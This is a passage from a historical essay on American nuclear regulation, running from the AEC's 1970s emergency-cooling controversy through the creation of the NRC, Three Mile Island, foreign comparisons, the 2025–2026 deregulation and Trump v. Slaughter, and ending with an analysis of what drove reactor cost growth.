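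In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests with an electrically heated model of a reactor core. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of the two to four in a real plant, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to judge emergency cooling in real plants. In March 1971, Price told the safety advisers that the regulatory staff was unsure of its position. His staff doubted that it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that the emergency cooling systems in several plants under review were adequate.

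The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly. It kept the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, which was demanding faster licensing. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. The criteria in effect limited the heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to protest against the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts but expressed them less harshly.

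The AEC then held public hearings to settle the issue for all plants at once instead of arguing it in every licensing case. The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, taking up 135 days and producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They put disagreements among the AEC's experts on the front pages. The final rule made some small but important changes to the interim criteria.

The AEC's defenders can fairly point out that the agency imposed real costs on utilities within months of the tests, and that a year and a half of hostile questioning did not overturn its basic approach. No regulator could have removed the uncertainty in 1971. But an agency without an industry to protect would have had less reason to hide the tests or to rush out criteria before the task force reported. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC feared that a public debate would slow reactor orders and endanger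 support in Congress for the breeder. It is less clear that a separate regulator would have paused the licensing of large reactors until the evidence came in. It would have faced the same power shortages, and Congress might well have pressed it just as hard.

### How the official historians judge the AEC

The AEC's staff did demand things the industry disliked, such as backup equipment. The AEC also turned down proposed sites at Bodega Head and Malibu in California because of the earthquake danger. It never promised that accidents could not happen. Beck told the Joint Committee in 1967 that nobody expected a reactor to release its radioactivity into the environment but that nobody could say "with full certainty" that it would not.

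Utilities accused AEC officials of excessive caution while environmentalists accused them of negligence, but criticism from both sides is weak evidence that they had found the right balance. An agency can be slow about paperwork and also careless about an important risk, and an understaffed one is quite likely to be both.

George Mazuzan and Walker, who wrote the first volume of the official history, are fairly sympathetic to the AEC's intentions up to 1962. Walker is more critical of the decade that followed, although he stresses how little anyone knew. Both men worked for the NRC, which has an interest in showing that separation was necessary. Walker says the agency gave him full access to its documents and did not interfere.

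Walker and Wellock credit the AEC with "20 years of conscientious regulation" but say it left unresolved safety questions and growing public doubts. They also think it gradually lost credibility by putting its military and promotional work first. The evidence that the AEC lost credibility is stronger than the evidence that plants were unsafe. Promotion affected what the AEC told people, what it chose to study and how it interpreted its legal duties. It is much harder to find a technical standard that the AEC clearly set too low to help the industry, partly because nobody yet knew what the right standards were.

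### The end of the AEC and the Joint Committee

By 1973 the AEC had few defenders. It had embarrassed itself again in Kansas, where it announced in 1970 that it would bury highly radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons. It had not studied the geology thoroughly. The state geologist and other scientists challenged the choice, and by 1972 events had proved them right. One congressman described the agency as "falling apart" (quoted in NRC, 2014).

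According to the NRC's *History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should handle promotion and regulation, but for different reasons. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse and expected a separate regulator to be stricter. Many in the industry were tired of delays and disputes, and hoped that an agency that only regulated would issue licences faster.

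The matter became urgent after Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States in October 1973. Nixon wanted more electricity from nuclear plants, so he asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing them and presumably do it more quickly. The government also wanted to bring its scattered research on coal, nuclear power and other energy sources into one agency. The AEC's laboratories and technical staff were an obvious base for this, but an agency responsible for every kind of energy was an odd place for a nuclear safety regulator. Congress therefore had a reason, largely unrelated to the regulators' record, to move them out.

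Holifield, who had promoted atomic power for almost three decades, brought the final bill back from the House-Senate conference. The House of Representatives' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) records that the bill's title still used the name "Nuclear Energy Commission" for the new regulator. The final law changed this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made the agency's regulatory role clear.

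President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the AEC's two successors started work on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over licensing, inspection and writing safety rules. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the weapons programme, the national laboratories and the development of new reactors, along with energy research from other parts of the government. ERDA merged into the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977, according to *Atomic Fission*, a history of the break-up (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The laboratories, which the DOE (2025) calls central to the move from the AEC to ERDA, moved to the new department too.

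The 1974 Act left the Joint Committee in place, and it now oversaw both the regulator and the promoter. But Holifield retired from Congress that year, and the committee had lost much of its authority along with the AEC. In January 1977 the House took away its power over legislation. Congress abolished it later that year and divided its work among several other committees, so the NRC had to answer to members who had not built their careers on atomic energy.

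## Did a separate regulator stay independent?

The NRC opened in January 1975 with no role in developing reactors, but it took over the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished cases. The American Nuclear Society lists five commissioners as the first to be sworn in, and at least two of them came from the AEC. William Anders, the chairman, had been an AEC commissioner, and Marcus Rowden had been its general counsel. Any improvement from separation therefore had to come with many of the same people doing the same work.

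Walker and Wellock think the separation did change one important thing, because the AEC's regulators had answered to commissioners who also wanted reactors built, whereas the NRC had the final say on safety and no development programme to weigh against it. An early example is the NRC's handling of the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had commissioned in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The final version, published in October 1975, put the risk from reactors far below the risk from fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics inside and outside the NRC objected that the study had missed many of the ways an accident could happen and that its data did not support its summary. In January 1979 the commissioners publicly withdrew their full endorsement of the summary.

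The NRC disowned an accident study that had been comforting, though it took more than three years to do so. The AEC, by contrast, had hidden a frightening study in 1965. The NRC's reversal concerns only one document, but it is fairly good evidence that the new agency was more candid about risk.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after that statement, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

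The containment building held, and Walker and Wellock report that less than 20 curies of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped, though about 144,000 people left the area during the crisis. One projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths among the two million people within 50 miles at 0.7, which implies about a 50% chance (e^−0.7) of no extra deaths.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), was almost as critical of the NRC as of the company that ran the plant. The members saw evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the agency, especially among senior officials below the commissioners. They thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

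For example, they said the NRC was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed. If a safety problem affected many plants, the staff could label it "generic". Individual applicants could then get a licence without solving it, and often nobody set a deadline for solving it. The damaged reactor still had several open safety issues when the accident happened, 13 months after the NRC had granted its operating licence. Inspectors often relied on the companies' own records without checking independently, and the NRC made very little use of its limited power to impose fines.

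Promotion does not explain everything that went wrong, though. The Kemeny commission put at least as much weight on what witnesses called a "mindset", the belief that safety was a matter of equipment and that the worst danger was a large broken pipe. A large break happens so fast that machines have to respond, while a small leak develops slowly enough that the outcome depends on the operators. Neither the NRC nor the industry had studied small leaks, or trained operators for them, nearly as thoroughly as large breaks. The NRC had also inherited this mindset from the AEC, but the AEC's fiercest critics had shared it. They had spent much of the 135 days of hearings in 1972 and 1973 arguing about emergency cooling after a large break. A regulator with no interest in the success of nuclear power could easily have made the same mistake.

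The neglected warnings are harder to excuse. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, pointed out that operators at another plant had mistakenly shut off the emergency cooling. The engineer urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. NRC staff had raised similar concerns about small leaks, but no one followed them through. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later reviewed eight inquiries into the accident. Its report, *Three Mile Island* (1980), concluded that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but, given its approach to licensing, had not considered most of them important.

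### Too many commissioners

The 1979 investigators worried more about weak leadership than about political interference. The Kemeny commission found that the five NRC commissioners were unsure what their job was. It also criticised the rules that kept them from discussing licensing cases with some of their key staff. The AEC had introduced these rules in the early 1960s to keep hearings fair. The commission thought the NRC applied them too strictly, so a safeguard for independence had made the agency harder to run.

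The Kemeny commission wanted to replace the five-member body with a single administrator. The administrator would serve a long term that did not match the president's, but the president could remove them at any time. To balance this, a separate committee of up to 15 people would oversee the agency and the industry and report to the president and Congress at least once a year.

The NRC had also commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980. Rogovin's group thought the agency was hardly managed, and it too recommended a single administrator.

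The GAO found similar problems that month but was less sure how to fix them. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* said that the NRC had relied too heavily on the AEC's policies and procedures. It blamed the agency's "slow, indecisive, and cautious" performance on the commissioners, who had mostly let the staff decide when a new policy was needed and how to write it. The auditors thought a single administrator would solve the leadership problem, but that policy might then change abruptly with each new administrator.

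Carter kept the five commissioners but used a reorganisation plan to give the chairman more executive power, particularly in an emergency. GAO, the audit office, commented on the plan in *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* and described the NRC's first five years as complacent.

Other changes were more substantial. The NRC says it paid much more attention after 1979 to operator training, emergency planning, the operating histories of plants and accidents that begin with small failures. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own members. The Kemeny commission had also asked for safety questions to be settled before companies made large financial commitments, much as Judge Edgerton had in the Fermi case. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence that let a company get approval to build and operate a plant before construction began.

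The NRC could still give way to a licensee. In late 2001 its staff suspected that nozzles on top of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio were cracking, and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, but the NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, officials with no duty to promote nuclear power had still put a company's finances ahead of a safety concern.

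Congress also put pressure on the NRC. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that set the agency's budget, threatened deep cuts unless it regulated less rigidly. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues describe the 1990s as the NRC's "near-death experience" in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of attempts to reform the agency. The NRC responded by concentrating inspections on the equipment that mattered most to safety. This may well have been an improvement, and the Kemeny commission had itself complained that the volume of rules distracted people from safety. But the episode also showed that a legally separate agency still depends on politicians who may want more nuclear power.

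### Britain and Japan

Britain separated its regulator from its reactor builders well before the United States did. In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for bombs caught fire at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. Radioactive iodine settled on nearby farms, and officials stopped the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, designed and operated reactors and also judged their safety.

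Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959, and the new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate began work the following year. It was not fully independent, because the inspectors belonged to the Ministry of Power, which was responsible for the country's nuclear power programme. The law also exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's sites, so the site of the fire did not need a licence until a new state company took it over in 1971. In 1975 the inspectorate moved to the Health and Safety Executive, an agency with no energy programme. In 2014 its successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, became a separate public body.

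Britain has not had a reactor accident as bad as Windscale since, but the inspectorate deserves only part of the credit. The Windscale reactor was a crude military machine that blew its cooling air straight up a chimney. Later power stations had much safer designs, regardless of who inspected them.

Japan kept regulation and promotion together for longer. Starting in 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inspected power reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs within the ministry. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

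In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. It said the regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity, and that the regulators had not made the company act. Critics of the AEC alleged similar failings, but the evidence here is stronger than anything in the American record, because the neglected hazard was the one that destroyed the plant.

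In September 2012 Japan gave responsibility for nuclear safety to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. A rule discouraged its staff from going back to the ministries that promoted nuclear power. The authority showed that it could refuse a utility in November 2024, when it rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first such rejection. But the authority also had stricter standards to apply, and the public had turned against nuclear power, so the old regulator might have become tougher after Fukushima too.

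Japan had already promised to keep regulation and promotion apart. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each member to ensure an "effective separation" between its regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Japan was a member throughout the years when its regulator was part of the economy ministry, and its government maintained that the arrangement complied. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. Members report on themselves and question each other at meetings. The NRC, which licenses American reactors, also wrote the American report, *The United States of America Tenth National Report*.

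Accident records cannot really show whether separation works. Suppose separation halves the chance of a serious accident, from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A country that runs 50 reactors for 20 years would have about a 90% chance of avoiding a serious accident with separation and about an 82% chance without it. Most such countries would have a clean record either way. France's record is therefore weak evidence against separation. Its nuclear inspectors worked under government ministries, including the industry ministry, until 2006, and it ran dozens of reactors without an accident as severe as Three Mile Island.

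How regulators handled bad news is more informative. In both Japan and the United States, officials who worked alongside promoters kept quiet about unwelcome evidence or failed to act on it. After separation, American regulators withdrew a reassuring study and Japanese regulators turned down a reactor, decisions their predecessors would have found harder. However, Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse suggest that a separate regulator can still be too trusting of the companies it oversees. Governments also tended to separate regulation from promotion after an accident or a scandal, when they were changing many other things, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from separation.

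### Efficiency joins the mission

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate had passed by 88 votes to 2, to speed up the licensing of new kinds of reactor. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a statement that it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

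This was a fairly small step back towards the joint mandate. The 1954 Act had made the growth of an industry part of the AEC's job, so a shortage of orders looked like the agency's failure. Under the 2024 law, the NRC still has no duty to get reactors built. Supporters of the law could also reply that every regulator has to consider benefits in some way, because no reactor that gets built is perfectly safe. The word "unnecessarily" creates a risk, because a reviewer who asks for another test now has to expect to be asked whether it was necessary, often before anyone can know.

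President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He wanted the country to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050. He ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months. It would also have to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, unless the applicant caused the delay. He also told it to reconsider its radiation standards and limit its outside safety advisers to the work the law required.

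Three weeks later, on 13 June, the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had dismissed him without cause and contrary to existing law. A White House spokeswoman replied that organisations do better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

No president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before. There is no public evidence that Hanson lost his job over a particular vote, and one dismissal does not show that the other commissioners changed their votes. But they now knew that a fixed term no longer protected them, and the president had given the agency a deadline for rewriting almost all its rules.

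The White House also gained a say in the rules themselves. Presidents since the 1980s have had their budget office review important regulations before agencies issue them, but independent commissions were largely exempt. In February 2025 Trump extended the review to these commissions, and the NRC now includes a section on it in its final rules.

### The rules as they stand

In early July 2026, the NRC published a 553-page proposal that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The agency proposed eight rules with comment periods in July and August, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. The alliance, which supports new reactors, said in September that the NRC had nearly finished proposing everything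 Trump had asked for.

The agency then began to make the changes final, and three of the autumn's rules affect the checks that earlier regulators relied on.

Companies may now support applications for commercial reactors with test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War). The NRC completed this rule on 22 October, its first major change to reactor regulation under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the plant they want to build.

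Repeating a good test would be wasteful, and the NRC says it will judge the safety of each commercial plant independently. But the rule gives a bigger role in licensing to evidence from the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power. The AEC's regulators similarly relied on its reactor developers for safety research. How independent the NRC's judgments are will depend largely on whether its staff have the time and expertise to question the department's evidence.

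On 30 October the NRC finished a rule on contested hearings, where members of the public can challenge a licence. Newsroom America reports that the rule created three hearing tracks. The NRC expects the simplest disputes to take around six months and most others to end within about a year.

The third change concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts whose doubts about the Fermi reactor the AEC overrode in 1956. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, under a rule the NRC announced on 12 November. The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage unless someone raises a serious objection. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule.

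The Kemeny commission also thought that the advisers should not have to review every licence application, so reformers can cite it in support of this change. But the commission wanted to strengthen the advisers by letting them choose their cases, giving them more staff and requiring the agency to answer them formally, while the new rule reduces their workload without the added powers.

The proposal that has worried critics most, which the NRC made in July 2026, would drop the requirement to keep radiation exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the fixed limits. Anyone licensed to use radioactive material has had to meet both requirements for about 50 years. Under the proposal, licensees would instead have to take more protective steps as workers' doses approached the limit (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the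 agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and did not expect much change at existing plants. The agency said it planned to finish the rule within months.

The legal limits would stay the same, as Nieh says, but the limits alone have rarely determined how much radiation people receive, as the low releases of the 1960s showed. The principle that the NRC wants to drop requires companies to stay well below the limits when they reasonably can. Without it, the agency would rely on its remaining standards and on industry practice, which may be enough at established plants with good habits but is less certain to be enough at new companies under pressure to cut costs.

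The general argument for the reforms is that the NRC had become slow in ways that did little for safety, and that a predictable process with deadlines would let its experts spend their time on real problems. Longstreth and colleagues find that the current changes are producing real gains in efficiency. They also warn that badly targeted changes could damage public confidence, the NRC's independence and the consistency of its rules, all of which they consider essential to nuclear power's past growth. The AEC lost much of its authority this way, by taking public trust for granted.

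The critics do not yet have an unsafe reactor to point to, and they may not for many years, even if they are right.

### Trump v. Slaughter

On paper, the law protected Hanson when Trump dismissed him. The 1974 Act lets the president remove an NRC commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same three grounds as in the 1946 Act. The Supreme Court had upheld this kind of limit on removal in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had disagreed on policy with a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and tried to dismiss him. The Court held unanimously that a president could remove purely executive officers at will, but not members of a body whose work was mainly like that of a court or a legislature.

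In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the same commission, because keeping her on was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove people who exercise presidential power, because voters can hold only the president accountable for what those people do. The FTC enforces about 80 laws, which Roberts called the very essence of executing the law. The Court had already narrowed the 1935 decision several times. "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it," Roberts wrote, as quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

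In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted that dozens of commissions, including the NRC, would probably become purely executive agencies. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) also describes a concurrence by Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. The same question applies to the 1946 Act, which gave the AEC control of every atomic plant in the country while limiting the president's power to dismiss its members. Congress might have given the AEC less power without that limit.

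Slaughter's case concerned the FTC, so no court has yet struck down the for-cause rule in the NRC's own statute. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School makes the same point about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets, and says it is unclear whether a president will dismiss a member and whether that member will go to court. A member who sued would probably lose. Joel Eisen, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told Clark and colleagues that no legal doctrine now stands in the president's way. The NRC writes binding rules, grants licences and fines companies, all of which look like executing the law as Roberts described it.

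The Court has left room for some exceptions. Roberts cited the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, as an example of an institution whose offices do not necessarily carry executive power. In a separate case, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in office while lower courts heard the dispute. Nobody has yet shown what legally separates a central bank from a safety regulator, but if the test is whether an agency makes and enforces rules, the NRC does not qualify for an exception.

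The ruling also weakens the requirement for members from both parties. By law, no more than three of the five commissioners at either the NRC or the FTC may belong to one party. NPR points out that a president can now remove the other party's members and leave their seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC. This would be a little harder at the NRC, which needs at least three members present to do business, but three members of one party would be enough.

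This could also strengthen the NRC in some ways. The Kemeny commission, which thought the agency was too soft on industry, wanted the president to be able to dismiss its head. A president who cared about reactor safety could use that power to remove someone complacent. But the GAO's 1980 warning may be the better guide to the next few years, because a future president could replace the commissioners and reverse their policies just as quickly. Companies that plan to run a reactor for forty years or more have reason to dislike that, even if they welcome the current rules.

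The law still requires the commissioners to find that a reactor will adequately protect public health and safety before they license it, and opponents can still ask a court to overturn a decision that lacks evidence. But judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgement, so they are better placed to catch a missing explanation than to notice that a regulator has stopped asking difficult questions.

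## Did regulation hold back nuclear power?

President Trump's 2025 order to the NRC rested on the belief that regulators had held nuclear power back, and people who oppose an early authority over AI often start from the same belief. It combines the claims that the government monopoly of 1946 kept private companies from building reactors sooner, that AEC and NRC safety rules made reactors too expensive, and that the NRC blocked plants that utilities wanted to build. Only the first claim is directly about the 1946 Act.

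### The monopoly and the first power reactors

The Soviet Union connected a very small reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, to its grid in June 1954. Britain began supplying electricity in 1956 from Calder Hall, a state-owned plant that also made plutonium for bombs. The AEC had lit a few bulbs with an experimental reactor in Idaho in December 1951, but its first full-scale power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not start up until December 1957.

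Britain and the Soviet Union left private companies even less room than the United States did, yet both opened nuclear power stations first, so it is hard to blame the American delay on public ownership. The AEC had other priorities, mainly weapons and submarine reactors. The submarine work later helped the utilities, because most of the reactors they bought used the pressurised-water design the Navy had developed at public expense.

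Private demand was weak before 1954. In 1951 the AEC let four teams of utilities and manufacturers study secret reactor data. The teams concluded that power reactors were feasible but would not pay for themselves by selling electricity, at least for some years. Their plans depended on the government buying the plutonium for bombs, so they were asking for something close to a defence contract.

The first utility to order a reactor mainly because it expected nuclear power to be cheaper than coal did so in 1963, nine years after Congress opened the field. If Congress had changed the law in 1951, a company might have finished a plant like Dresden, which opened in 1960, two or three years earlier, but it probably could not have sold many more.

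Britain's head start did not give it cheap nuclear power either. In 1965 its state electricity company chose a new gas-cooled design for a large station, Dungeness B, which did not produce electricity until 1983. The AEC and NRC had no part in that delay.

### How American costs grew

Critics have stronger evidence for their claim that American reactors became far more expensive. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. Their cost, including financing, rose from about $700 per kilowatt of capacity in 1982 dollars for the earliest plants to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975.

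About three quarters of the increase was in the "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in one night and pay no interest. Later plants needed much more labour, material and equipment. Utilities expected the plants they began in 1974 and 1975 to have an overnight cost of $615 per kilowatt, but the actual cost was $2,346.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

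Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticised the original study for picking favourable data and including early demonstration reactors, which they considered misleading guides to commercial costs. They also objected that it left out interest. Suppose a utility borrows the same amount at the end of each year of construction at 10% interest. If construction takes T years, each dollar of overnight cost (the cost without interest) grows to (1.1^T − 1) / (0.1 × T) dollars by completion. That is $1.22 after five years and $1.59 after ten, so the slower plant costs about 30% more for the same overnight cost.

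The criticism weakens the paper's more optimistic findings, especially for countries where no one has independently checked the figures. But the contrast with the United States probably holds. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst who has studied reactor costs since the 1970s, found that the real cost per kilowatt of France's 58 reactors rose by 3 to 4% a year. He had estimated about 13% a year for American plants of the 1970s.

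Regulation is an obvious possible explanation for why reactors cost more in the United States than in France, but the two countries also ordered and designed them differently. One French state company ordered nearly all of the country's reactors in large batches, while dozens of American utilities hired different engineers to design different plants.

Lang (2017), in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, makes the much bolder claim that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does if its early cost trend had continued. He finds that costs fell as the industry grew until 1967 and rose afterwards. His estimate assumes that a trend from the industry's first years could have lasted half a century. The early figures also include small experimental reactors, and General Electric and Westinghouse sold their first large plants at a loss. The reversal he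 finds came eight years before the NRC opened, so at most it could be evidence against the AEC.

### Dividing the blame

Researchers first looked for the effect of regulation on cost with regressions, which estimate how cost changes with one factor when the others stay the same. Komanoff's 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* covers 46 reactors that utilities finished between 1972 and 1978. He had no good direct measure of regulation, so he used the country's total nuclear capacity, assuming that a growing industry attracts more rules. In his equation, each doubling of that capacity raised the cost of a new plant by about 49%, while each doubling of the number of plants an engineering firm had built lowered it by 7%.

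The equation fitted the data very well, but nuclear capacity grew every year, so the fit could also have reflected anything else that was getting worse over the same period. The Energy Information Administration ran into the same problem when it found that neither industry size nor a count of regulations predicted costs better than the date construction began. It concluded that it could not separate the effects of regulation from those of management with the available data.

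The agency did find that utilities that managed their own construction had overnight costs about 35% lower than those that hired outside managers. Since all worked under the same federal rules, good management must have made a large difference. Komanoff had earlier found higher costs at six plants that utilities designed and built themselves, but the agency's sample included 18 self-managed plants.

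*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares plants in different parts of the country. Nuclear plants cost more to build in places with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. Federal rules were the same everywhere, so this suggests that local opposition added to the cost, perhaps because opponents in those places made more use of hearings and lawsuits.

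Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, broke down the costs by component. They first looked at 107 American plants and found that costs rose even among plants with the same standard reactor. For three of the four designs they examined, the first plant built was the cheapest.

They then compared 61 categories of cost for one type of plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. New rules did add to these costs by requiring more analysis, inspection and paperwork. But indirect costs also rise when a manager plans badly and has to pay supervisors for longer, so they are not simply the cost of regulation, as people sometimes assume.

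Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on the site. About another 30% came from research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell. Most of the rest came from falling productivity that they could not tie directly to safety rules. In the surveys they cite, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

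The 30% figure can't be applied to whole plants, because the model covers only direct costs for a building that made up 3 or 4% of a plant's cost. The researchers also had to judge how to divide each fall in productivity among several causes, and they counted the new design as research, although safety was one of its aims. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that the main cost of regulation is in the hardware. The EPR, a recent French design, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as earlier commercial reactors. If regulators forced those design choices, a study of interference on building sites would miss most of the added cost.

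In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) divide the blame among a project's participants. They start from two government cost models of an American plant entering service in 1987, a well-run version that took 72 months to build and a typical one that took 98. Including interest, the typical plant cost $1.31 billion more. Their model attributes 40.6% of that difference to design and management, 26.1% to construction subcontractors, 22.2% to the regulator and 11.2% to equipment suppliers. It attributes only 13% of the delay to the regulator.

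These numbers are less precise than they look. The regulator's share of the wasted work is largely what remained after the researchers chose values for the skill of the engineers and builders. When they assumed less skilled builders, the subcontractors' share of the cost rose to 38.2%. The comparison also leaves out any rule that affected both plants equally. If the NRC had doubled the cost of every reactor in the country, comparing a good project with a typical one would not show it.

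### Rules that changed during construction

Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute puts more of the blame on the government. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), he argues that changing the rules while plants were under construction did the most damage. The number of regulatory guides, which tell companies how they can meet the rules, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. He reports that plants still under construction at the time of Three Mile Island cost 2.8 times as much as those finished before it and took 2.2 times as long to build.

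Pielke is probably right about how the damage happened. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned through about 1,600 cables, including some for emergency cooling. The NRC later required plants to separate or protect such cables. This is a modest change when a plant is still being designed, but in a half-finished building workers may have to tear out cables, move pipes and wait for new drawings.

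But comparing plants finished before and after the Three Mile Island accident exaggerates the effect. Plants already badly behind schedule were more likely to be unfinished when it happened in 1979, so the later group contained many projects that were in trouble before the accident.

The causes could also worsen one another. A new rule could force a redesign, the redesign could leave workers idle, and the delay could expose the plant to the next rule. The real interest rate on construction loans was negative for five of the years between 1971 and 1981, so delay was fairly cheap, but after 1981 real rates were high and delay became more expensive. If a rule then delayed a plant by a year, the utility could reasonably blame the extra interest on either the rule or the high rates, and counting the full amount under both would double-count it.

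Applied Decision Analysis, a consulting firm whose work the Energy Information Administration reviewed, studied the histories of individual plants. The average unit had 43 months of construction delay, 53% of it from redesign and rework. Utilities caused another 22% by deliberately slowing construction. The redesign figure is consistent with Pielke's argument, but builders also redo work because the first drawings were wrong.

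### When utilities stopped ordering

The claim that the NRC blocked new plants is the easiest to test, because a utility had to order a reactor before the NRC could refuse it. Published counts differ by a few reactors, but the pattern is clear.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | Calvert Cliffs ruling |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | Hearings on emergency cooling begin |
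| 1973 | 42 | 0 | Oil embargo begins in October |
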